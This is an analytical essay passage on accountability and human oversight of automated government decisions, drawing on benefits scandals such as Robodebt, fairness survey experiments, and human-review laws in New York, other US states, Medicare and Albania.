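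Senior people were blamed most clearly in the Netherlands. In Australia, the inquiries named agency heads and senior officials, but the most serious findings led to no prosecution, and the former agency heads had left before anyone could discipline them. Michigan comes closest to an accountability sink. The state paid, the director changed jobs, and no public process settled who had decided to let software find people guilty of fraud. Any of these officials might truthfully reply that many people were involved in the decision, but philosophers who doubt responsibility gaps would point out that each case also had identifiable people who were warned and carried on.

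These cases don't support the idea that fear of blame reliably keeps humans in office. Two of the agencies removed their overseers to save money or time, and seem not to have worried about who would be blamed if the software failed. Michigan later restored human overseers, citing accuracy, and Australia hired people because the website didn't work. The agencies may have had unstated motives, but the record doesn't reveal any.

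### Failures that never reach an inquiry

All four systems became scandals, so we can't use them to estimate how often automated systems fail. Nor can we use them to estimate how often a cautious agency kept an overseer and avoided a failure, or how often an overseer took the blame for a small failure that no newspaper reported. An agency might reprimand a caseworker, or not renew her contract, without leaving any public record, so these cases probably understate how much blame falls on junior staff.

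The failures that become public may also differ from those that don't. Robodebt affected hundreds of thousands of people, so welfare groups and journalists could see a pattern. The royal commission began only in 2022, after a change of government, and a new government has less to fear from investigating its predecessor. Dutch parents depended on a few persistent lawyers, reporters and members of parliament. Horizon's victims won in court because 555 of them sued together, and Parliament cancelled the convictions only after a television drama in January 2024 had made the case famous. A system that harms a few hundred scattered people may never attract anyone with the time to investigate it.

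The record also depends on what inquiries choose to examine. The royal commission made disciplinary referrals only for people who could still face a penalty. Agency heads and the minister for the public service added others, including former officials, but the taskforce examined only 16 people. The watchdog's report dealt with six people and a few events. Neither the taskforce nor the watchdog was trying to identify everyone who had contributed. No caseworker is on the list of those at fault, which is good evidence that the inquiries didn't blame caseworkers, but weaker evidence that no manager blamed them.

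Agencies can also keep a failure from becoming public by conceding to the people who fight hardest. In 2019 a recipient named Masterton challenged her Robodebt in the Federal Court. Government lawyers told the department that averaging could not establish her debt. The department could defend the method in court or recalculate what she owed using other evidence. It chose to recalculate, hoping that a debt of zero would end the case before a judge could decide whether averaging was lawful. The court made its declaration only in the case of a second claimant, Amato. If both had accepted a corrected bill and dropped their cases, averaging might have continued.

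## Surveys on why people want a human to decide

In the benefits scandals, blame went mainly to agencies and their leaders, so the public doesn't seem to need a caseworker to blame after a failure. People may still want a person to handle each case, perhaps to have someone to blame if things go wrong, or to get reasons, a hearing or a careful look at their case. Survey experiments that ask participants how fair a decision seems can distinguish between some of these wishes.

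Researchers ask about fairness because people obey the law partly because they see its procedures as fair, a finding associated with the psychologist Tom Tyler. People tend to rate a decision as less fair when a machine makes it. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) call this difference the human-AI fairness gap in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*. These ratings are indirect evidence about blame, since a person can think a decision unfair and want it changed without blaming anyone.

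### Reasons and signatures

Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed 4,250 people in Germany letters from public authorities about three applications. An Afghan asylum seeker had asked to move from a reception centre in Cologne to one in Hamburg, closer to his sister. A mother wanted a bilingual daycare place near home for her three-year-old, and a graduate had applied for a master's course in psychology. Some participants saw letters signed by an official, while the others saw unsigned letters that began with a sentence explaining that the decision was fully automated.

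The researchers also varied the reasons given in the letters. In some letters the authority gave no reason, in others it said only that it had followed the "applicable regulations", and in others it set out the general criteria. The most detailed letters added a sentence about the individual case, with either a causal or a counterfactual reason. In the daycare example, the causal reason was that the centres the mother had chosen were full, and the counterfactual reason was that she could have received an offer if she had considered centres further away.

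Participants rated the outcome and the treatment of the applicant on a scale from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the two. The table shows how far each letter scored above or below a signed letter without reasons. The figures come from the researchers' regression, which controls for application type and participants' age, gender, education and parenthood.

| Reasons in the letter | Signed by an official | Fully automated |
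|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.58 |
| "Applicable regulations" only | +0.40 | −0.28 |
| General criteria | +0.34 | −0.10 |
| Criteria and a counterfactual reason | +0.74 | +0.53 |
| Criteria and a causal reason | +0.82 | +0.64 |

When the letter contained no reasons, an official's signature raised perceived fairness by 0.58 points. Adding a causal reason to an automated letter raised it by 1.21 points, about twice as much, so an automated letter with an individual reason seemed fairer than a signed letter without one. Once the letter contained an individual reason, the signature added only about 0.2 points. This difference was too small to distinguish from chance in the refugee and university cases, but it was still 0.26 to 0.36 points in the daycare case.

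Participants valued the signature much less when they were given an individual reason. This suggests that they didn't value it mainly for giving them someone to blame, since learning that the daycare centres were full doesn't identify a culprit. But the reason may have convinced them that nobody did anything wrong, so they had less need for someone to blame. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because nobody asked participants whether they wanted to hold anyone responsible.

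An individual reason also helps when the decision is wrong. The woman with the refused housing claim, for example, would learn which income the office had counted and could dispute it. If she had only the caseworker's signature, she would know whom to ask but not what to dispute.

Even a reason that tells the applicant nothing about the case can raise fairness ratings. Mentioning the "applicable regulations" raised the rating of an automated letter by 0.3 points. In the university example, signed letters with this empty reason scored higher than signed letters that set out the criteria, perhaps because those criteria were long. Henning and Langenbach note that German administrative law exempts some automated decisions from the duty to give reasons, although their results suggest that reasons improve ratings most when a machine decides.

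The experiment used cases with simple criteria, and the researchers wrote the reasons themselves. A learning system that relies on correlations may not be able to give a true causal reason. A counterfactual reason is easier to produce, but there are usually several, and some may concern things the applicant can't change. The experiment didn't test how people would react to such reasons, or to reasons for a decision that required judgement.

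### How much the human has to do

An agency might also make an automated system seem fairer by involving a person. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, tested how much that person has to do. They asked 1,598 people in the United States about police choosing where to search people for weapons, a school choosing pupils, and an immigration officer choosing where to settle refugees. Each decision depended on a prediction, such as a pupil's chance of graduating.

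Each participant read about one of four procedures. In one, a human made the whole decision. In another, an algorithm made it and nobody could override it. In the other two, an official used an algorithm but had the final say. With high involvement, the official consulted the algorithm and also analysed every case. With low involvement, the official usually relied on the algorithm alone and analysed only some cases. Participants rated the procedure's fairness from 1 to 7 without learning how any case ended.

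| Procedure | Police searches | School admissions | Refugee placement | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.89 |
| Algorithm and high human involvement | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 |
| Algorithm and low human involvement | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 4.84 |
| Algorithm alone | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.64 |

High involvement scored highest overall and the algorithm alone scored lowest, though still above the middle of the scale. Low involvement scored about as well as a human working alone, except in school admissions, where participants thought it less fair. The official in the low-involvement procedure resembles a nominal overseer, because in most cases no person examines the facts. But she has full authority to depart from the algorithm's prediction, which many caseworkers lack.

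The participants came from an online work platform, and most were men with a college degree, so the ratings may not represent American opinion. But newer studies of courts have similar results. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), 7,651 participants judged sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions in two experiments. The researchers varied whether a human, an algorithm or both took part and, according to NJB's seminar announcement, *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, whether the judge's review was thorough or brief. Giving a human judge the final say eliminated the human–AI fairness gap even when she barely reviewed the recommendation, although the gap closed completely among White and conservative participants but not among everyone.

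Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, also found that people rated AI judges as less fair than human judges, both in their procedure and in how they treated people. Participants saw decisions made by a human and an AI together much as they saw human ones.

The surveys on brief review best support the idea that people want someone to blame. A judge who barely looks at a recommendation adds little thoroughness and probably little accuracy, but she can be made to answer for the decision and punished. If people mainly wanted a careful decision, they would have been much less satisfied with her brief review than with a thorough one.

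Other explanations also fit. Participants may have assumed that even a hurried judge would stop an absurd result, or they may think that only a person has the right to send someone to prison. These experiments didn't vary whether the judge could face consequences, so they can't establish that her exposure to blame made the difference. A direct test would compare a judge who is immune from penalty with an automated court whose director would lose his job over serious errors. The wish for someone to punish would explain a good deal if participants preferred the automated court, but not if they still preferred the judge.

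These results also suggest that an agency may keep a nominal overseer, even if she takes none of the leaders' blame, because the public accepts its decisions more readily. The earlier model left out this motive. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) describes human intervention as a person with the competence and authority to change an algorithm's output doing so. A claimant who receives a signed letter can't tell whether the signer had that competence or authority. The overseer in the model costs £6 in pay for each decision. If the aim is acceptance, an agency that already knows why its program refused a claim could probably print the reason for less and, by Henning and Langenbach's figures, would gain more acceptance.

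### Whether people doubt the machine's accuracy

To test whether people prefer a human because they expect a machine to make more mistakes, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked participants how accurate they thought each procedure's predictions were. The human alone scored 4.90 out of 7 and the algorithm alone 4.83, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Participants still thought the algorithm less fair, and the fairness gap hardly changed after allowing for expected accuracy. Expected accuracy did help to explain why people liked high human involvement, which they thought would produce the best predictions.

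Participants probably underrated the algorithm. Researchers have found for decades that statistical models usually predict better than people, and most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied did worse when they overrode one. People might change their minds if they knew this. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach review studies by Wang (2018) in which information about the accuracy of bail procedures affected how fair Americans thought the procedures were. But Hermstrüwer and Langenbach read Wang's results as consistent with their own, in that accuracy alone doesn't explain the dislike of algorithms.

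People also care about who suffers from the errors. A study of bail by Harrison and others suggests that opinions of a system depend on how its false positives, the people it wrongly flags as risky, are distributed across groups. An agency that announced only its program's overall accuracy could therefore leave a reasonable objection unanswered, because a fraud program might be right 95% of the time and still make most of its mistakes about people with irregular wages.

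### A hearing before a robot judge

Some legal theorists think a decision procedure should do more than reach the right answer. Lon Fuller argued that the distinguishing feature of a court is that it lets a person present evidence and arguments. Jeremy Waldron holds that such procedures respect the person by treating her as someone with a view of her own. If a machine can't respond to arguments, it can't treat her this way, however accurate it is.

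Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia tested whether ordinary people agree. Their first experiment involved a refund for a damaged camera, bail before trial and a sentence for manslaughter, according to the US National Center for State Courts (NCSC, 2023). The person lost each time, and received the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether there was a hearing, and whether the reasoning was easy to understand.

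Participants thought human judges were fairer than AI judges. But a hearing raised the ratings of both, and understandable reasoning also narrowed the gap. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia call this algorithmic offsetting. In some comparisons, participants thought an AI judge with a hearing or a clear ruling was as fair as a human judge without one. This matters for benefits offices, where many claimants get no hearing before a decision.

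The researchers also examined why people preferred human judges. Beliefs about the accuracy of the result and the thoroughness of the process explained more of the gap than beliefs about whether the person had a voice or the judge understood her. They describe this analysis as exploratory, and its result seems to conflict with Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, who found that expected accuracy did not explain the dislike of purely algorithmic decisions.

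The findings may conflict partly because the questions and cases differed. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked how accurate a prediction was, such as a refugee's chance of finding work, before anyone knew the outcome. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia asked about a person who had already lost, and their questions also covered thoroughness. A participant might believe that a program predicts well on average and still doubt that it considered everything in one defendant's case. Participants who disliked a procedure may also have rated it lower on every question, which would make any of these beliefs look like a cause of their dislike.

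People who read a vignette only read about a hearing, and someone who had actually argued with a machine might find the experience worthless. A feature on robot judges in the American magazine The Nation (2026) makes this objection, arguing that they compute rather than deliberate and so can't make people feel heard. The objection seems strongest for a defendant who wants a judge to take in his remorse, and weaker for a claimant who only needs the office to look at a payslip.

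### When people would rather have the machine

How much people prefer a human depends on who they think that human is. In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's policing case, a police officer working alone scored 4.51, almost the same as the algorithm's 4.50. The researchers suggest that Americans had lost trust in the police after repeated abuses such as the murder of George Floyd in 2020.

In an experiment that Miller and Keiser published in 2021, Black participants preferred automated red-light cameras to a police officer after they saw a picture suggesting that the local police employed too few Black officers. Unlike a camera, an officer can be disciplined for a bad traffic stop, so this preference suggests that the participants cared more about avoiding unfair treatment than about having somebody to punish for it.

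In *Bureaucrat or Artificial Intelligence*, Gaozhao, Wright and Gainey (2022) found something similar in welfare. They ran a conjoint experiment, in which participants chose between two possible reviewers of welfare applications and the reviewers' features varied at random. A reviewer could be an AI system or an official, and the officials differed in race, gender and years of training.

Participants of all races generally preferred a Black woman with five or six years of training. They thought AI was more efficient than officials but less able to treat people equitably. Black participants preferred a Black official to AI, but had no clear preference between AI and an official of another race. Wanting someone to blame can't explain this pattern, because a white official can be blamed as easily as a Black one. The welfare setting is closer to the fraud and housing cases than a courtroom is,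 although the researchers chose it partly because they regarded the stakes as low.

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach review other cases in which people favour machines. Students surveyed by Marcinkowski and colleagues (2020) thought an algorithm was fairer and less biased than a committee in university admissions. Public employees studied by Nagtegaal (2021) preferred a human for complex tasks that are hard to quantify, and an algorithm for simple ones. Araujo and colleagues (2020) found that people rated algorithms as fairer than humans when a decision had severe consequences, such as criminal charges. That last result is hard to reconcile with the experiments on bail and sentencing, so the seriousness of a decision doesn't reliably predict what people want.

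Much benefits work would count as simple under Nagtegaal's distinction. Most people might let a program add up wages and compare them with an income limit, provided the records are right. Deciding whether a claimant meant to deceive the office requires judgement, and people would probably want an official to do it.

### When a decision costs people something

People may care more about accountability when they stand to lose. *Holding AI Accountable Like Herding Cats* reports three survey experiments, with 1,135 participants in China, on how legitimate people consider AI decisions. Accountability mattered most when the decision left citizens worse off, and effectiveness mattered more when they benefited. This resembles Weaver's argument that voters react more strongly to losses than to gains.

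The result suggests that people would object little if an agency automated approvals, and more if it automated refusals, debts or accusations of fraud. But those who lose a benefit may want an explanation and a correction, and the result doesn't by itself show that they want an official to suffer.

Evidence from child protection also suggests that people want more than one thing from these decisions. *Algorithmic governance* (2025) tested the opinions of citizens and public administrators in a Nordic welfare state. Transparency about the algorithm and leaving discretion to a human both made decisions seem more legitimate, and both effects were larger among administrators than among citizens. Administrators may understand better what can go wrong, or they may value discretion because it is their own. If the people who design these procedures care more about human discretion than the public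 does, they may keep a human overseer partly to satisfy themselves.

### Which wishes need someone who can be punished

Satisfying people's wish for reasons doesn't require a person who can be punished. Henning and Langenbach's results suggest that an automated letter could largely satisfy it in simple cases, as long as the reason given is specific and true. The agency has to make sure the reason is true, because a program that misreads a payroll record will produce one that is clear and specific to the person but false.

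Software could accept a payslip, recalculate a claim and explain what changed. But if the claimant disputes a rule or has a circumstance the program can't represent, the hearing must involve someone with the authority to depart from the program's result. That person needs time and access to the file, but could do the job well without any threat of dismissal.

Thoroughness and equal treatment depend on how the agency works as a whole. It can test the program, publish its errors for different groups and employ people to check a sample of cases. Participants in Gaozhao and colleagues' study thought AI was less capable of equity, and an agency that showed otherwise might change some minds. It would probably persuade fewer people in a community that already distrusts it, because the evidence would come from the agency itself.

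Some people may want whoever decides to have something to lose. That wish can be met only by the possibility of sanctions, not by an explanation alone. It could partly explain why people prefer a judge who barely reviews a recommendation, and it could explain the remaining gap in the daycare letters. But the signer needn't be the one at risk, since Dutch results from Alon-Barkat and colleagues suggest that people will also hold the organisation behind the system responsible.

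A benefits agency could test this before spending money on signatures. It could send some claimants an automated letter with an individual reason, a phone number for an official who can change the decision, and the name of the manager responsible for the program. Others would get the same letter with a caseworker's signature added. If both groups accepted the decisions equally often, the signature would add nothing the public wants.

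## Whether human review rules keep people in post

The law might not allow an agency to drop the caseworker's signature. Many governments now require a person to review what a program decides or recommends, and their rules are evidence of why lawmakers want that person there. If lawmakers wanted her to catch errors, they would have to give her the time and information to do so, whereas putting her name on the decision would be enough if they wanted someone to blame.

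### What 41 policies ask of the overseer

For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green of the University of Michigan collected 41 documents on such oversight. They were 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance and ten documents about risk scores in American criminal courts and child protection. He sorted them by what they require of the human.

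| Demand | Documents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on decisions made "solely" by automated means | 20 | Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) |
| A human with discretion to depart from the output | 14 | A Canadian directive under which a human makes the final decision in high-impact federal cases |
| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | A Washington State law on facial recognition |

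The limits on solely automated decisions are the easiest to get around. If they are read literally, a caseworker's twenty-second signature is enough to take a decision outside their scope, which gives agencies a reason to employ nominal overseers. Many of these policies also let people request human review afterwards, but that helps only those who know about the right and can wait for a remedy. In December 2023, after Green's article appeared, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole by ruling that the German credit agency SCHUFA was itself making an automated decision when it produced a score that a lender then relied on heavily.

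Rules that give the overseer discretion assume that she will use it well. Green cites many studies of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. People fail to act because the system gave no alert, or follow its advice despite contrary evidence. London police officers who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged three times as many to be correct as actually were. American judges depart from risk scores more readily, but this usually makes their decisions worse, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

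None of the seven policies that call for meaningful oversight defines it precisely. Green finds that they expect the overseer to have the authority to override the algorithm, to understand how it works and to weigh all the relevant information. Judges already have the authority to override. Explanations don't reliably help, and in some experiments they made people trust incorrect recommendations. Training reduces automation bias without removing it, and people shown a risk score give more weight to risk without noticing.

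Some official guidance treats rare disagreement between an overseer and the algorithm as a sign that the decision is really automated. This pressures overseers to override the algorithm now and then, whether or not it is wrong. Green argues that if policymakers trust an algorithm only when people frequently overrule it, they should improve it or stop using it. He also describes an old problem with automation, in which an agency buys a program because it predicts better than its staff, then asks the same staff to judge its predictions, which is harder than making them.

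Most of this evidence concerns forecasts, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. A benefits caseworker usually checks a fact about the past, which a payslip may settle. Michigan's fraud findings, for instance, were wrong less often when an employee took part. Green himself cites a study in which child protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, caught many of an algorithm's errors. His conclusion that people can't reliably oversee algorithms is probably too broad for this kind of work, although it is hard to dispute when a caseworker never sees the bank records.

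### Whom the rules protect

Green also argues that these policies help agencies and vendors escape accountability. One of his examples is the Austrian employment service's "second opinion" defence, but a case from Detroit is a clearer example.

Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the first known arrest of this kind in the United States. The three companies behind the system immediately blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. According to the chief, the system was wrong 96% of the time. He and the companies had deployed it in the American city with the largest share of Black residents, although its accuracy on Black faces was known to be poor.

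In Detroit, unlike in the benefits scandals, a public body disciplined the staff closest to a program's error while its leaders defended the program. The detective was not a typical moral crumple zone, though, because he could have investigated further before the arrest. Green accepts that the operators could have been more thorough, but he objects that their carelessness drew attention away from the decision to buy the system. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) makes a related point about design, arguing that arrangements with a human in them often fail for reasons outside that person's control and that the law should avoid unproductive "scapegoating".

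Better overseers wouldn't fully answer Green's objection. He argues that if Detroit's officers had caught every false match, it would have become harder to question whether police should use facial recognition at all.

### Making the agency justify the system first

Green proposes a two-stage process to move the burden from the overseer to the institution. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing. It would first check that the use doesn't cross a "red line", meaning that it would be unjust however accurate the algorithm was. Green puts police facial recognition in that category. The agency would then consider how much individual discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is, judged by rigorous tests, openness about how it works and the stakes of an error.

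| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or wholly automated | Mainly or wholly human, with the algorithm used only where research shows a benefit |
| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or wholly human, with the algorithm used only where research shows a benefit | Wholly human |

If people and the algorithm are to work together, the agency must also show that they do it well. Green suggests testing the arrangement on laypeople in a laboratory, then on the staff who would use it, and tracking overrides once it is running. In the second stage, the public or an elected body would review the report and could reject the system. Since 2018, Cambridge, Massachusetts, has similarly required its departments to get the city council's approval for surveillance technology.

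An agency that gave its caseworkers twenty seconds per fraud finding would struggle to pass the first stage, because it would have to show evidence that they catch errors at that speed. Its leaders would have signed the report, so a tribunal or a parliament would later know whom to question. Accountability in Bovens's sense concerns past conduct, so approval in advance doesn't qualify, but it would leave the record needed to hold someone accountable.

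Green's proposal depends on honest reports, and officials like those who misled colleagues about Robodebt could write a misleading justification. Publication would at least have given welfare lawyers a chance to object before the first letter went out. Reviewing every program would take time, so Green limits the process to high-stakes uses.

### Nine reasons to want a human

Green asks whether overseers can do what policymakers hope. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price find that policymakers rarely say what they hope overseers will do. The paper identifies nine roles that a "human in the loop" might play. The table applies each role to the woman whose housing claim was refused because of a one-off payment.

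| Role | What the human might do in the housing claim |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Notice that the payment wasn't a monthly wage |
| Resilience | Stop the program if it began to refuse everyone |
| Justificatory | Give the woman reasons for the refusal |
| Dignitary | Treat her as a person rather than a record |
| Accountability | Bear liability or censure for the decision |
| Stand-in | Prove that the office has done something about the risks of automation |
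| Friction | Slow the process down |
| "Warm body" | Keep a job |
| Interface | Help her deal with the system |

One person can play several of these roles at once, and some of them have nothing to do with accuracy. A regulator who wants friction may accept worse performance to get it. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans are now in the loop as stand-ins, whether or not they achieve anything.

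They divide the accountability role by how much power the person has. A doctor who consults a program and makes up her own mind can fairly be held responsible. A person with no real influence is what Elish and Tim Hwang called a "liability sponge", who bears the lawsuits and professional penalties. She is also a moral crumple zone if this protects someone else, such as the people who designed or bought the system.

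Their example of the second is the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which collided with another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors. The captain had put an error-prone navigation system into manual mode, without knowing that this removed safeguards and let crew members transfer steering control between stations by accident. The on-screen indicator of which station was steering was too small for the helmsmen to notice. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers. Nobody who had developed or deployed the system is known to have faced consequences.

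In the "warm body" role, a person protects her job by being present, however little she contributes. Crootof and colleagues find it predictable that the American Medical Association prefers the term "augmented intelligence", which implies that software assists doctors without replacing them. A union that asks for human review on grounds of accuracy or dignity may also be protecting its members' jobs.

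### New York's law on automated decisions

The New York State Assembly presented the *Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-Making in Government Act* (2024), or LOADinG Act, as a way both to improve human oversight and to protect workers from displacement. The 2024 text allowed state agencies to use automated systems for benefits and other decisions that affect people's rights only with continued "meaningful human review". Reviewers had to understand the system's risks and limits, have training in it, and have the authority to approve, deny or modify its decisions. The definition didn't mention time for review.

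The act also required an impact assessment at least every two years, with tests for accuracy and bias. At least one person responsible for the human review had to sign it, and the agency had to send it to the governor and legislature at least 30 days before using the system. If the assessment found discriminatory results, the agency had to stop using the system. These rules came close to Green's first stage, but they didn't require evidence that the reviewers could do their job, and they had the reviewers sign rather than the agency's head.

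According to the Manhattan Institute's *New York's LOADinG Act*, the bill dealt only with governing the technology for a year. Three days before it passed in June 2024, an amendment added job protections, barring agencies from using automated systems to displace staff or take over their duties. The Manhattan Institute is a conservative think tank that opposes the law, but its account is detailed, and the texts of the bills support its main points.

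Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2024. On 14 February 2025, according to Byte Back, a newsletter on technology law, she signed a revision that repealed the human review and impact assessment requirements but kept the ban on displacing staff. A law signed in December 2025 partly restored both requirements and extended the job protections to schools and public universities. Another revision, in February 2026, repealed the restored requirements and extended the protections to counties, cities, towns and villages. Both times, legislators repealed human review before it had bound any agency.

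The job protections are now much broader than they were at first. The New York State Senate's amending bill (2026) forbids using AI systems to dismiss or displace employees, cut their hours or transfer "existing duties and functions" to software. CSEA, a public employees' union, tells members in *Protecting Local Government Employees from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the law protects them from displacement. The teachers' union NYSUT (2025) similarly described human review as a way to protect "the important role public employees play" in running the state.

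New York's statute still includes the warm body role from Crootof and colleagues' list, but no longer includes the corrective role. The reasons are harder to establish because the governor and legislative leaders negotiated the revisions in private, though the sponsor's memorandum for the first revision described some of the original provisions as unnecessarily burdensome. Assessments cost agencies money immediately, whereas a ban on replacing staff costs little until an agency wants to replace them. Nothing in this record suggests that legislators kept people in their jobs because they wanted someone to blame.

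The protections may also be narrower than they seem. They apply to AI systems that directly affect the public, and their definition of AI excludes basic automation and systems that follow pre-recorded rules. A simple averaging program like Robodebt's could probably replace a compliance officer in New York without breaking this law. The Manhattan Institute argues that uncertain managers will read the ban broadly, but it has found no formal dispute under the act so far. The protections expire on 1 July 2028 unless legislators renew them.

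### Human review elsewhere in the United States

Other states have passed review requirements with less attention to jobs. Montana Legislature's *HB 178* (2025) requires "a human in an appropriate responsible position" to review certain decisions and recommendations, which suggests that legislators cared about who would answer for those decisions. Kentucky's 2025 law requires agencies to disclose when AI substantially influences a decision about a resident, and requires human review for consequential outcomes, according to Ungovr's *Kentucky*, an unofficial summary. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025) found that only about 9% of the AI bills it tracked became law that year, and that most of those concerned the government's own use of AI or state investment. Legislators seem more willing to put conditions on their own agencies than on companies.

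The federal government requires human review of refusals in a Medicare trial called WISeR. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the Medicare health insurance programme for older and disabled Americans, began the trial in six states in January 2026 and will run it until the end of 2031, according to its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. Technology companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare should pay for treatments that CMS considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes and knee arthroscopy for arthritis. Norwood's *New WISeR model puts CMS squarely in the preauthorization business* reports that licensed clinicians will make every recommendation not to pay.

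Requiring a clinician for refusals fits the survey evidence that accountability matters more to people when a decision leaves them worse off. But the companies earn a share of the spending they prevent, which the law firm Jones Day (2025) warns may increase denials. It adds that similar payments have led to bad results for providers in Medicare audits. CMS replies that companies have an incentive to get decisions right the first time. It will monitor denials, and can cut a company's payments or remove it from the trial, according to DLA Piper (2026). The American College of Physicians' *CMS Introduces Prior Authorization Model That Incorporates Artificial Intelligence in the Process* (2025) still warned of unintended consequences.

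These sanctions fall on the company, which controls the software and the workload. A professional board can also question the clinician and take away her licence. That makes her more accountable than a benefits caseworker, but it doesn't ensure that her decisions are right. Medicare Advantage, the part of Medicare that private insurers run, already requires a physician or another qualified professional to review refusals on medical grounds. Patil and Hoadley report that its patients appealed 11.7% of refusals in 2023 and won nearly 82% of the appeals. Insurers therefore reversed about 96 of every 1,000 refusals, and nobody knows how many of the rest were wrong. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and some appeals succeed because the doctor sends better records.

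### Albania's virtual minister

Albania has gone further than any American state in naming a machine as a public decision-maker. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, a virtual assistant on the government's online services portal, as a minister that would take over decisions on public tenders and make them free of corruption. The opposition called the appointment unconstitutional and challenged it in court.

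Diella can't be a minister in the sense that matters for accountability, because a parliament can question a chatbot but can't impose consequences on it. The president's decree dealt with this by making Rama responsible for setting up Diella and for how it works. On paper, then, any sanction would fall on the politician at the top, not on a procurement officer who signs what the software recommends. That is roughly the chain of command that Schmitz and Bryson took from Weber.

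The public presentation of Diella works against the decree. If Rama tells a losing bidder that an incorruptible machine awarded the contract, he is doing what Rubel and colleagues call laundering, because people still choose the criteria, write the tender documents and maintain the software. In December 2025, according to Albanian press reports, a court placed the head of the state agency that had built Diella under house arrest while prosecutors investigated suspected tender rigging, which Diella was supposed to make impossible.

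### How much work a signature preserves

A rule that requires a human reviewer doesn't determine how much reviewing gets done. If an agency makes 10,000 decisions a year, reviewing each for ten minutes takes 1,667 hours, which is about one full-time job. Reviewing each for twenty seconds takes 56 hours, or about a week and a half. Both would comply with a rule that requires only a sign-off, so the agency could keep the role of reviewer while cutting the work to a thirtieth.

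| Time per decision | Hours for 10,000 decisions | Full-time posts for 1 million decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1,667 | 100 |
| 2 minutes | 333 | 20 |
| 20 seconds | 56 | 3.3 |
| 1.2 seconds | 3.3 | 0.2 |

The last row is realistic. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had signed off more than 300,000 refusals in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna disputed the report and said the process concerned payment for care that patients had already received.

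The arithmetic also changes the earlier model of why an agency might keep an overseer to take the blame. At twenty seconds per decision, her signing time costs only £2,000 of her £60,000 salary. If she could still take 60% of a £5 million loss and introduced no extra errors, the agency would break even with one public failure every 1,500 years. Fear of blame could therefore explain why signatures survive almost everywhere, but it gives the agency no reason to pay for any review beyond the signature.

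Duties other than signing decisions would preserve more work. If 5% of the people affected complained, and an official spent two hours investigating each case, the agency would need 1,000 hours a year, 18 times as many as signing takes. Checking facts before a decision takes the most time. At Robodebt's rate of 20,000 letters a week, checking each file for an hour would have required more than 600 officers, which helps explain why the department dropped the checks.

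New York's unions seem to have understood that a review requirement protects only workers' place in the procedure, while a ban on transferring existing duties to software protects the hours they work. The drawback of the ban is that it applies even if the software would do the task better and nobody would lose a job.

### Decisions that nobody reviews

Governments also make millions of decisions that no official looks at. Since 2017, German tax offices have been able to assess a person's tax entirely by software if nothing in the return needs an official's attention. A taxpayer who wants an official to consider something can write it in a free-text field, which takes the return out of the automatic process. More generally, German administrative law allows fully automated decisions only where a statute permits them and the decision leaves no room for discretion.

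European data protection authorities count speeding fines based purely on camera evidence as automated decisions, and the GDPR allows such decisions when a law authorises them with suitable safeguards. In a 2002 article, Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described how the administration of Dutch traffic fines and student grants had become a "system-level" bureaucracy. The officials who used to decide individual cases had mostly gone. Those who remained designed the systems, turned the law into rules for them, or handled questions and objections from the public.

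These arrangements have caused much less trouble than we would expect if the public needed someone to blame for every decision. They probably survive because the facts are usually clear, the rule leaves little to judge, the sums are mostly modest, and a person can contest the result before an official or a court. In Green's terms, they combine a trustworthy system with little need for discretion. Robodebt seemed to fit this description, but the tax records it used didn't show fortnightly earnings.

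Some places require a person's signature even here. New York City's speed camera fines rest on a certificate sworn by a city technician who has inspected the images. The vehicle's owner is liable whoever was driving, so the technician has little to decide beyond whether the images show the right number plate. The certificate is useful as evidence in a hearing, but presumably nobody wants the technician punished for a wrong fine.

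### Whether liability will keep people in work

Some economists think responsibility could become a lasting source of human work as software takes over other tasks. Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu argued in 2026 that when machines can produce almost anything cheaply, people's capacity to verify the results and take responsibility for them will be scarce. On this view, people who can credibly take that responsibility will be worth more as output grows. Gao and Huang similarly hypothesize that pay will depend on how much risk a worker can absorb.

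Other economists expect much less. Pascual Restrepo has modelled an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. People may still have jobs, but their share of total income falls towards zero. Anton Korinek has written about "nostalgic" jobs, such as judge or priest, which machines could do but which a society might reserve for humans, though only for as long as people want this.

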